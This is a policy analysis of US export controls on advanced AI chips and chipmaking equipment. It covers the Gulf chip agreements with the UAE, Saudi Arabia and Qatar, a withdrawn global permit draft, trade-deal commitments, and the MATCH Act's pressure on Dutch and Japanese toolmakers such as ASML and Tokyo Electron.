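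The two versions can require different amounts of investment. Suppose a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $40 billion in Abu Dhabi and $50 billion in Texas. The UAE would have to spend $50 billion in Texas to match the capacity, but only $40 billion to match the spending, which would buy 0.8 gigawatts there. Under either version, it is hard to tell how much of the investment is new. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, had joined OpenAI's Stargate data centre project in the United States in January 2025, four months before the chip agreement. The UAE Embassy in Washington says a progress report showed the country well ahead of its first-year investment targets, but those targets cover energy, aviation and health care as well as AI.

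The number of chips is also uncertain. TechInformed, relaying Reuters and Bloomberg, described a preliminary deal for 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, from 2025 to at least 2027. The licences that followed came slowly, partly because of the investment term. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained about how long the UAE's investment commitments were taking to settle. BIS issued the first licences in October 2025, for chips worth several billion dollars, but none went to G42. According to a Bloomberg story on NDTV, they went to American companies with facilities in the UAE, including Oracle, and only after the UAE had made concrete plans for a matching investment.

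The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, dated 19 November 2025, approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi company. That number is small compared with a reported 500,000 a year, but large by the standard of the old diffusion rule. Nvidia rates the GB300's processor at about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 60,000. G42's allowance therefore came to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the basic cap that the rule had set for a whole Tier 2 country.

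Deliveries took longer still. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on 8 May 2026, almost a year after the agreement, that a first batch had arrived. He gave no quantity. Microsoft had already installed American chips in its own UAE data centres under separate licences. The embassy's page on *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* dates the first 500 megawatts of the campus, a tenth of the planned total, to 2026.

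### What the UAE has to do about security

In May 2025 the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States and to protect American technology from diversion. The two governments also agreed to tighten checks on who uses the campus and to reserve its computing power for American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres) and approved cloud providers. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would let American officials see whether anyone was gaining improper access to its clusters.

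Outsiders cannot judge how strict the detailed conditions are. When Commerce approved the 35,000 chips, it mentioned "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but said BIS was still discussing them with the companies. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish them so that other governments would know what a trusted partner must do.

In July 2026 BIS turned part of the bargain into a published rule. It moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, normally the most favoured group, but made an exception for AI chips. Sellers still need a licence unless every recipient belongs to one of these groups:

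- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027.

Unusually, BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become American companies by the date set for them. If they don't, they must apply again to keep their status. The rule does not specify what becoming American would involve. The change would give Washington legal power over G42 that no promise from a foreign firm could match, but it would also make G42 less of a national champion for Abu Dhabi.

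The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved buyer may receive, but BIS kept its separate restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* describes an "advanced-computing carve-out", which is more accurate than the headlines about licence-free chips.

Chip security was only one reason for the change. BIS also cited the UAE's investments in the United States, its export control system and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) likewise links the decision to the UAE's growing role in Iran policy. A government can't follow the same route to better access just by tightening its customs checks.

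### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips on the day it received approval for 35,000, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). Reuters (via KFGO) valued 35,000 of the chips at about $1 billion. Commerce set the same security and reporting requirements as for G42. Its statement did not mention a matching investment, although the White House had already counted $600 billion in Saudi deals.

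TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that systems built on AMD chips were serving Humain's customers. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced about 27,000 more processors, with up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting in the last quarter of the year. Of that capacity, 50 megawatts is for an American customer that The National could not name in *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

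Qatar has the largest published allowance. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 23 November 2026). A third are for QAI, the national AI company, and the rest are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. BIS is to monitor the conditions, which cover physical security, remote access and customer checks. In *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), the software company iFynx found no confirmed sale by early December and noted that Qatar has far fewer data centres than its neighbours. Qatar may therefore never use the full allowance.

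| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips announced for the national company | Up to 35,000 GB300s; no published limit since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Up to 100,000 through 2028 |
| Chips for American operators | Licences worth billions of dollars; eight companies now exempt | Some capacity for American customers | Up to 200,000 through 2028 |
| Investment | US data centres to match the UAE's own; $1.4 trillion pledge | $600 billion in deals | Economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion |
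| Published security terms | Customer checks, aligned regulations, US view of G42's clusters | Unspecified security and reporting requirements | Physical and remote access controls, customer checks |
| Deliveries | First batch announced in May 2026 | AMD systems running by August 2026 | No confirmed sale by early December 2026 |

### A global version, drafted and withdrawn

In early March 2026 reporters learned that Commerce officials wanted to turn the Gulf approach into a general rule. The draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Tom's Hardware describes three bands, measured in GB300s:

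- For up to 1,000 chips, the seller would go through a quick approval. That is about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the annual small-order limit in the diffusion rule.
- For larger orders, the buyer would need Commerce's go-ahead before anyone applied for a licence. It would have to disclose its business activities, be open about its operations and possibly admit American inspectors.
- For 200,000 chips or more under one operator in one country, the buyer's side would have to commit to investing in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give security assurances in talks with Washington.

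Accounts of the conditions for the top band differ. Alper and Nellis, citing a document that Reuters had seen, wrote that officials were considering either investment or security guarantees. If a government could choose between them, an ally with good security would have faced a much lighter demand.

Suppose a Japanese cloud company wanted 250,000 GB300s for one site in Japan. At the price Reuters used, the chips would cost about $7 billion. At Humain's ratio of chips to power the site would draw nearly 800 megawatts, and the whole project might cost $20 billion with servers, networking and buildings. Under the stricter account of the draft, the order would have gone like this:

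1. The company asks Commerce for permission to proceed, describes its business and agrees to possible inspections. Under the diffusion rule it would only have signed a certificate, because Japan was in Tier 1.
2. The Japanese government opens talks with Washington and gives assurances about security.
3. The company, or Japan on its behalf, commits to investing in American AI infrastructure. The draft's ratio is unknown, but the reported UAE term would mean another $20 billion.
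4. The seller applies for the licence, and BIS decides.

Tom's Hardware overstates the cost of such a ratio when it concludes that chips would become twice as expensive for foreign buyers. The company would still own whatever the second $20 billion bought. If the American investment earned 6 per cent a year and the company could have earned 8 per cent elsewhere, the condition would cost it $400 million a year. The cost might be close to nothing for a company that already wanted to build in the United States. A company that could not raise the second $20 billion would have to build a smaller cluster.

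It might also have avoided the top band. Two Japanese companies with 125,000 chips each would fall below its threshold, as would one company with 150,000 in Japan and 100,000 in Australia, unless BIS added the sites together.

Commerce confirmed on 5 March that it was discussing how to formalise the approach behind its Middle East agreements. It denied that this meant a return to the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." People familiar with the draft told Reuters that it also looked quite burdensome. The draft was harsher on allies in one respect, because they would be asked to invest in the United States, which no one was asked to do under the diffusion rule.

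The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) quotes a former official who thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration over how to combine AI dominance with national security. An administration official said only that the discussions had been preliminary, according to *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Washington has since kept negotiating with individual governments. Today the Japanese company could generally buy its 250,000 chips without a licence.

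### The American AI Exports Program

The administration has also tried to make American technology easier to buy. In an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, Trump told the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" export packages, which must include chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The companies name the target countries, say who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help they want.

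That help can include loans and guarantees from the Export-Import Bank, and investment or political-risk insurance from the Development Finance Corporation. The Commerce Department asked for public comments in October 2025 and for proposals in March 2026.

The order requires every package to comply with export controls, so a consortium in the programme would still need a licence to sell chips to Saudi Arabia. The programme makes the most difference to countries that can already get licences, or don't need them, but struggle to pay. These countries have had little to offer in Gulf-style bargaining. The foreign government also has to commit to less under the programme, because it is buying an American package and the security commitments fall mainly on the companies that supply it.

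### Export controls in trade agreements and declarations

Some governments have made promises about export controls as part of wider deals on trade. The wording decides how much each promise is worth.

In a joint statement with the United States on 21 August 2025, the European Union said it "intends" to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres, enough for about 1.4 million GB300s at the Reuters price. The EU also plans to adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States will "endeavor" to facilitate the chip exports once those requirements are in place. The statement is not legally binding, and it would be hard to carry out even if both sides tried, because European companies buy most of the chips and national governments, not the EU, issue export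 licences.

Malaysia accepted much firmer language in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade that it signed with the United States on 26 October 2025. The agreement says Malaysia "shall" cooperate on controlling sensitive technology, align with unilateral US export controls, and ensure that Malaysian companies do not backfill or undermine them. These treaty-style obligations take effect only after both governments complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. Malaysia's commitment would be useful to the United States because smugglers have used Southeast Asia as a route to China.

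Malaysia's main reward was a 19 per cent cap on American tariffs for most of its goods, with exemptions for some. Higher tariffs were also the obvious penalty for breaking the agreement. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them, which weakened that threat.

Signatories of the Pax Silica declaration commit to less. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres. Signatories state a shared intention to cooperate on supply-chain and technology security. The declaration is a political statement without the force of a treaty, and it gives nobody a right to chips. Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, and its state news agency later described the November agreements with Washington as part of the initiative. Signing may have helped Qatar, but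 it can't have been a general condition of approval, since Humain and G42 had their approvals before the declaration existed.

### Bargains compared with published tiers

The strongest argument for bargaining is that it gives U.S. officials leverage. They can ask the UAE for capital, which it has in abundance, and Malaysia for help with export controls, which matters more there than money. The diffusion rule offered every middle-tier government the same deal, so officials had no way to ask for an American ownership structure at G42 or a live view of its clusters. Deadlines such as G42's and the buyer's need for the next generation of chips also preserve some influence after the first chips arrive.

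Mixing several goals in one negotiation can make security requirements harder to enforce, however. An official who has just secured a large investment or help against Iran will be reluctant to endanger it over a gap in a data centre's records. A rule based only on security would be less open to such trade-offs. This worry is hard to test while the detailed requirements stay secret, because outsiders cannot see whether Commerce relaxed them.

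The diffusion rule's tiers gave companies little certainty, because BIS abandoned them four months after publishing them. If kept in place, published tiers should be easier to plan around than case-by-case approvals. A Polish company could have worked out from the rule how many chips it might buy in 2027, whereas a Saudi company has to guess what Commerce will approve next. The UAE agreement has lasted longer than the tiers did, but that may have more to do with who wrote it than with its form, and a later president could drop it just as easily.

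Bargaining has been slow for the buyer. The UAE waited about five months for the first licences under its agreement and a year for the first announced delivery. The Middle East Institute (2026) argues that such delays are expensive because AI chips are most valuable for only a short time before better ones appear, and it calls for a standard timeline between approval and delivery. A favoured ally under the tiers would not have faced such a wait. The failure of the March draft suggests, though, that Washington can reach a single agreement more quickly than it can make a global rule.

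Neither method looks fair. The tiers ranked some allies below others, and bargaining favours governments with sovereign wealth funds. Kenya, for example, could not offer to finance a gigawatt of data centres in Texas. The March draft would have extended the demand for money to treaty allies that had already earned trust by adopting export controls that reduced their own companies' sales. Since the draft was withdrawn, most allies have been better off than under either scheme, because their buyers generally need no licence.

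Case-by-case decisions also leave more room for favouritism. In its July rule, BIS said it intends to look favourably on chip licences involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, but gave no separate reason for singling it out. MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to the Trump family, for a $2 billion investment in 2025. The New York Times examined the two sets of dealings that September and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other, and the White House denied any connection. The list of eight exempt American companies omits Anthropic, also without explanation, though Anthropic may never have asked to be on it. Congress can do little about such individual choices because the executive branch issues the licences, an analyst told Hancock.

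The UAE rule borrows one useful feature from a published system by letting any company apply to join the approved list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS says it will consider the applicant's compliance record and ability to follow the rules, along with American security and foreign policy interests. The security and foreign policy criteria are broad enough to justify almost any decision. If BIS published its reasons and the security terms it attached, a rejected company could see what it had to fix.

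## Pressing allies to match US controls on chipmaking tools

The Netherlands and Japan matter to US policy as sellers, unlike the Gulf states, which came to Washington as buyers. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that China needs to produce its own advanced chips. If Chinese factories can get enough of these machines, a ban on Nvidia's chips becomes much less effective. Since 2022 the United States has tried, mostly through negotiation, to get both governments to block the same sales it does. The MATCH Act, a bill included in the negotiated text of the annual defence bill in December 2026, would set a deadline for the talks.

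### Why a US ban is not enough

Backfilling directly threatens American sales of etching and deposition tools, which remove and add thin layers of material on a silicon wafer, because Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in both. A Chinese factory that switches from Lam to Tokyo Electron loses a few months while it adjusts its process.

No American company makes lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon make immersion scanners, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a film of water to print finer patterns than older "dry" machines can. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used ASML's immersion scanners to make the 7-nanometre processor in a 2023 Huawei phone. Washington can stop sales of these scanners to China only by persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments or by claiming control over exports from their countries. US controls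 are very effective on their own only where an American firm dominates, as KLA does in some kinds of inspection equipment.

### The 2023 understanding

Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023. They never published it, so outsiders can only infer its terms from the national rules that followed.

Japan put 23 types of equipment on its control list that July, including tools for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. The rule does not single out China, but exporters need an individual licence for China and face simpler paperwork for 42 friendlier countries and territories. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September and covered some deposition tools and ASML's better immersion scanners, from the NXT:2000i upwards. ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, had never gone to China, because the Dutch government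 had withheld a licence since 2019.

The national rules left out two older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, although chipmakers can use them to produce 7-nanometre chips by exposing each wafer several times. They also left out dry lithography machines, many components and most servicing. The United States had already forbidden its citizens and residents to support advanced chip production in China without a licence, so ASML took its American staff off that work, but its Dutch and Chinese engineers could continue.

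BIS closed part of the lithography gap itself in October 2023, when it used the zero threshold for US content to claim control over shipments of the two older scanner models to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its own control list, which triggered the BIS waiver and returned the licensing decisions to the Dutch. The MATCH Act would apply the same sequence to many more machines, with the US claiming control and the ally regaining it by legislating its own controls.

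### What happened to sales

Sales to China rose after the controls began. An October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China found that the five largest toolmakers (Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam and Tokyo Electron) sold $38 billion of equipment there in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022. ASML's accounts show that its revenue from China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024. Much of the equipment went to factories making older kinds of chips, and some buyers were stocking up before rules tightened further. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, as saying that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second-largest Japanese one and the third-largest American one.

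In October 2022, American suppliers expected to lose substantial sales. Applied Materials estimated the effect at up to $2.5 billion in its next financial year, Lam at $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023, and KLA at $600 million to $900 million. Yet Applied's sales to China grew from about $7 billion in its 2022 financial year to $10 billion in 2024. The companies did lose sales, but demand for unrestricted tools more than made up for them.

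Tokyo Electron's sales to China roughly doubled in yen between the year to March 2023 and the year to March 2025, while Applied's rose by about two-fifths and Lam's by less than a fifth over similar periods. Backfilling would produce this pattern. But the weak yen exaggerates the difference, and the companies sell different mixes of tools, so the figures don't show how many orders moved from American firms to Japanese ones. ASML's growth isn't evidence of backfilling, because it had no American rival to replace.

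### What Dutch and Japanese law allows

The Dutch and Japanese governments could tighten their export controls without new legislation, at least for machines. Article 9 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lets a member state require licences for goods not on the EU's common list on public security grounds. The Dutch government used this power in 2023 and could use it again to cover every immersion scanner. Article 4 lets officials stop individual shipments of unlisted goods meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Japan's government can add goods and technology to its control list by order under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

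Servicing is harder to control. The EU's rules on technical assistance concern the same weapons and military uses, so they largely do not cover an ASML engineer who lives in Shanghai and recalibrates a scanner at a commercial chip plant. Dutch officials have more power over controlled spare parts and software that the engineer needs from abroad.

Allies find it even harder to impose controls on named companies. Japan keeps a list of foreign end users, but the list concerns weapons of mass destruction. The EU could blacklist a chipmaker through sanctions, but these require unanimity among its 27 member governments. Neither has an equivalent of the US Entity List or the FDPR. The Dutch government could therefore ban exports of a type of scanner to China within months, but would struggle to ban all sales to one Chinese chipmaker.

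### The threat in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which made pressure on allies official policy. The plan says the United States should encourage allies to follow its controls and not to backfill, meaning supply what US firms are barred from selling. If they backfill anyway, it says the United States should use tools such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) and "secondary tariffs" to bring them into line. A secondary tariff penalises one country for its dealings with another. For example, Washington might tax Dutch goods because ASML sells chipmaking tools to China.

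The plan also directs the State Department to lead work on a diplomatic strategy to get key allies to adopt matching controls. It favours agreements among small groups of countries over relying only on treaty bodies, and proposes new controls on the sub-systems inside chipmaking machines. The plan sets no deadlines and is not binding. The Supreme Court's ruling against the emergency tariffs weakened the threat of tariffs, although the president can still impose duties under other trade laws, most of which require an investigation first.

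The administration was slow to act on the rest. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) describes the administration as holding back updates to the controls and loosening curbs on advanced chips while Congress was trying to tighten them. The MATCH Act would legally require the administration to carry out a threat that is currently optional.

### How the MATCH Act would work

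Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, led the Senate version. The name stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), events would run as follows:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State departments list the tools and factories to cover.
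2. Meanwhile they press each allied supplier country to adopt two controls: a ban on the listed tools throughout China and other countries of concern, and a ban on supplying or servicing almost anything at the listed factories. They brief Congress on progress by day 90.
3. By day 150, Commerce applies both controls to American companies, whatever the allies have done.
4. By the same day, the two departments certify for each ally either that it has matching controls or that they have exhausted diplomacy and further delay would materially harm national security.
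5. If diplomacy with a country has failed, Commerce extends US controls to that country's exports. It can do this through the FDPR or by restricting the use of American components inside foreign machines. It also requires licences for servicing at covered factories and denies them.
6. The departments can delay the day-150 certification once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the secretaries of defense and energy agree. They must tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling in the meantime.
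7. If the ally later adopts its own controls, Commerce may lift the American ones. It must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its rules.

The list of tools must include all immersion DUV scanners, cryogenic etchers (which work at very low temperatures), machines for depositing cobalt, and tools for making the vertical connections in stacked chips. It must also include anything that already needs a licence for every destination in China. Existing foreign-owned factories in China are exempt from the countrywide ban as long as their owners keep them, which protects plants such as Samsung's in Xi'an.

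The named Chinese chipmakers are SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The restrictions cover all their factories, including those that make older chips for products such as washing machines, and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. The sponsors want to deny China both finished tools and the parts to build its own. "Servicing" includes remote diagnosis, software updates, training and sharing good maintenance practice.

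Some of the drafting probably goes further than the sponsors intended. The Senate text covers facilities owned by any company that has a joint venture, technology collaboration or similar arrangement with one of the named firms. Read literally, this could include the European factories of STMicroelectronics, a Franco-Italian chipmaker that has a production partnership with Hua Hong. Another passage lets officials certify an ally's success only if that ally controls "all semiconductor manufacturing equipment". The talks cover only the listed tools, so an ally could do everything asked of it and still not qualify.

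### How the bill changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) used the same 60-day and 150-day periods as the Senate bill, but its fallback was more automatic. Officials had to certify that every allied supplier country had matching controls, or else list the countries that did not and extend US controls to them. Under the Senate bill, by contrast, US controls on allied exports would start only after officials declared that diplomacy had failed. A reluctant administration could stall by never making that declaration, though it would miss a legal deadline.

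Foreign and American toolmakers objected to the early April text, which one expert called a "runaway train". Baumgartner then offered a narrower substitute that, according to Tom's Hardware, removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etchers but kept the core of the bill. The committee approved it on 22 April. In June Baumgartner drafted another version as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

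| | House bill, April | Senate bill, April | Baumgartner's amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify tools and factories | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Test for a tool that China can make itself | High volume and comparable capability | Enough for 75 per cent of demand in countries of concern, at a quality that outside chipmakers would accept | Officials work out the method |
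| Licence policy for the listed tools | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The longer, 240-day deadline is more realistic. Japan's controls took effect 177 days after the January 2023 understanding, and the Dutch controls after 217. Both governments would have missed a 150-day deadline even though they had already agreed on what to do, but they would have met the 240-day deadline, or the original one with its full extension.

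The Senate's test for Chinese tools is clearer than the House's. If chipmakers in countries of concern want 1,000 etchers of a certain type a year and Chinese companies can make 700 good ones, the type stays controlled. If they can make 750, it can be removed from the controls. Both April bills, however, make the comparison as of the date of enactment. If China learned to make a tool in 2029, American and allied firms could still be barred from selling it there, even though the ban no longer limited China's supply. The House bill would at least have expired in 2031. The Senate bill has no expiry date, and its clause on lifting controls depends on what allies do and doesn't mention Chinese progress.

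Baumgartner's June amendment added several ways to put pressure on companies. BIS would write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain the rules and the penalties, making it hard for them to claim ignorance later. BIS could also "clarify" how General Prohibition 10, an existing rule against servicing or otherwise dealing in illegally exported goods, applies to work on machines in China. In exchange, the amendment gave officials more freedom to decide which tools were chokepoints. Its examples included light sources, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place.

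### Into the defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the US armed forces, every year for more than half a century, so members like to attach measures that might not pass alone. Sponsors planned to attach the MATCH Act along with two other chip measures, the AI Overwatch Act, on sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips after sale. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that Beijing denounced the plan in July 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed on 3 December.

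The MATCH Act's place in the defence bill still looked uncertain a few days later. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the act too broad and thought Congress might postpone it to 2027. But on 8 December House Republicans released the negotiated text of the bill, which included the act.

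In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), McGuire said that negotiators had softened the original version. The softened version would still require a ban on using US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. The House could vote the same week. The Senate must also pass the bill, and the president must sign it, before any deadline starts to run.

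Shepardson and Freifeld report that the chip measures gained momentum after revelations about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The controversy has little to do with lithography, but it made votes against measures aimed at China harder to defend.

### What an ally stands to lose

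Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese customers provide about a fifth of the company's revenue, which would put its total revenue at roughly $45 billion. The loss might be smaller, since ASML could probably still sell dry machines to Chinese companies outside the covered groups. Tokyo Electron had sales of about ¥2.4 trillion in the year to March 2025, with a little over 40 per cent coming from China. At 150 yen to the dollar, its sales were about $16 billion, including about $7 billion from China. Many of these tools would also remain legal to sell, so the figures below are ceilings.

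| What happens | ASML | Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| Its government aligns | Loses up to $9 billion a year | Loses up to $7 billion a year |
| Its government refuses, the US enforces the FDPR and the company obeys | Loses up to $9 billion a year | Loses up to $7 billion a year |
| Its government refuses, the US enforces the FDPR and the company defies it | Keeps its China sales, but risks US parts and penalties that could damage the other $36 billion | Keeps its China sales, but puts much of the other $9 billion at risk |
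| Its government refuses and the US does not enforce | Loses nothing | Loses nothing and can take orders that American firms must give up |

Refusing to match US controls never costs an allied country's companies more revenue than aligning would, provided they obey American law. At worst, the US extends its controls to them and they lose the same sales they would have lost if their government had aligned. The threat to extend US controls therefore gives a government no revenue-based reason to align, so it would need some other reason to do so.

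A little algebra shows how much is needed. Let *L* be the revenue that alignment would cost, *p* the probability that the United States enforces its controls against an ally that refuses, *X* any extra penalty for refusing that comes with enforcement, and *R* any reward for aligning. Aligning costs *L* − *R*. Refusing costs *p*(*L* + *X*) on average. Aligning is therefore cheaper when:

*R* + *pX* > (1 − *p*)*L*

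With ASML's $9 billion at stake and no reward, an extra penalty worth just over $1 billion a year is enough to make aligning cheaper if the Dutch government thinks enforcement is 90 per cent likely. At 75 per cent the penalty must exceed $3 billion, and at 50 per cent, $9 billion. A reward's effect does not depend on the likelihood of enforcement, because the ally is certain to receive it.

The Senate bill's opening statement describes a diplomatic agreement, helped by "positive incentives", as the best path. The bill requires officials to assess such incentives for Congress but provides no money for them. The most concrete reward it offers is that Commerce may lift its own controls and leave licensing to the ally. That has some value to a government that wants to make its own decisions, but less if it must deny nearly every licence.

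The risk of Chinese retaliation also affects the choice. A Dutch minister who bans scanner sales makes the Netherlands a target. If the minister refuses and the US imposes the ban instead, the minister can tell China that it was Washington's decision. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers warned of stoppages. That dispute had other causes, but it gives the Dutch government a reason to leave the next unpopular decision to Washington.

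### Would Washington carry out the threat?

BIS could act quickly. Its December 2024 foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools exempts the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. Removing the Dutch and Japanese exemptions would bind those countries' exporters to the rule and achieve much of the alignment with US controls. Baumgartner's June amendment mentions removing such exemptions as one available method.

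ASML would find it hard to defy US controls. Its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes light sources for its scanners, and ASML also needs American software, staff and customers. In 2023 it stopped some sales of older scanners when BIS claimed control over them, before the Dutch government had acted.

However, the United States also depends on ASML. Intel's and TSMC's factories in Arizona can't make leading chips without ASML's machines, so the United States could not cut the company off without wrecking its own plans. It could more plausibly fine ASML or withhold particular parts. BIS would also have to detect breaches without much help from Dutch customs, and repair work is harder to detect than the delivery of a scanner, which takes several cargo planes.

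Presidents also have reasons to hold back. In November 2025 the Trump administration suspended its own rule on subsidiaries of listed companies as part of a truce with Beijing, and it has since loosened some chip controls. Allies could reasonably expect it to trade away the next restriction too. The MATCH Act would make this harder by requiring regulations by a fixed date, but officials could still interpret "the same practical effect" loosely enough to certify an ally that only partly cooperates.

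### Objections from allies and China

Dutch ministers object mainly to the method. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes a formal rejection that cited sovereignty as well as economic risk. Prime Minister Jetten and Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerdsma promised to do "everything in their power" to stop it. Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December, just after the text's release. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, says allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on each other.

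The sponsors reply that the bill starts with diplomacy and that the present arrangement is unfair to American companies. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, said in the sponsors' press release that foreign suppliers had been able to "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment". The complaint is reasonable for etching tools but fits lithography badly, because the Dutch government has given up sales for years and no American company makes a competing machine. The Dutch objection also has a weakness, because consultation has gone on since 2022 without closing the servicing gap.

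ASML came out publicly against the bill in December. It fears cascading effects across the chip industry, Boero (2026) reported in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*. China's commerce ministry had similarly warned in April that the legislation would "severely disrupt" semiconductor supply chains, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment*. The risk is real, although both have an obvious interest in continued sales. The covered Chinese firms also make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and their machines need regular maintenance. If several plants lost that maintenance at once, foreign manufacturers that buy those chips would have to find them elsewhere.

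Supporters of the bill count on the same dependence. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, expects that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. This may be the bill's fastest effect, because China has already bought hundreds of scanners that a ban on new sales would leave in place. Ending servicing would also give Chinese engineers a strong reason to learn to maintain the machines without ASML, and some owners would take scanners apart for spare parts.

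### Does pressure speed up Chinese substitutes?

Critics argue that the controls push Chinese chipmakers towards domestic equipment, and some evidence supports them. NAURA, China's largest toolmaker, doubled its revenue from about 15 billion yuan in 2022 to 30 billion in 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Chipmakers now have to try untested local machines that they would once have avoided, and the toolmakers learn from their complaints.

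It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and was aiming for self-sufficiency well before October 2022. NAURA's growth also came during a general boom in Chinese factory building, in which foreign toolmakers did well too. NAURA's 30 billion yuan is about $4 billion, roughly a tenth of what the five leading foreign firms sold in China that year.

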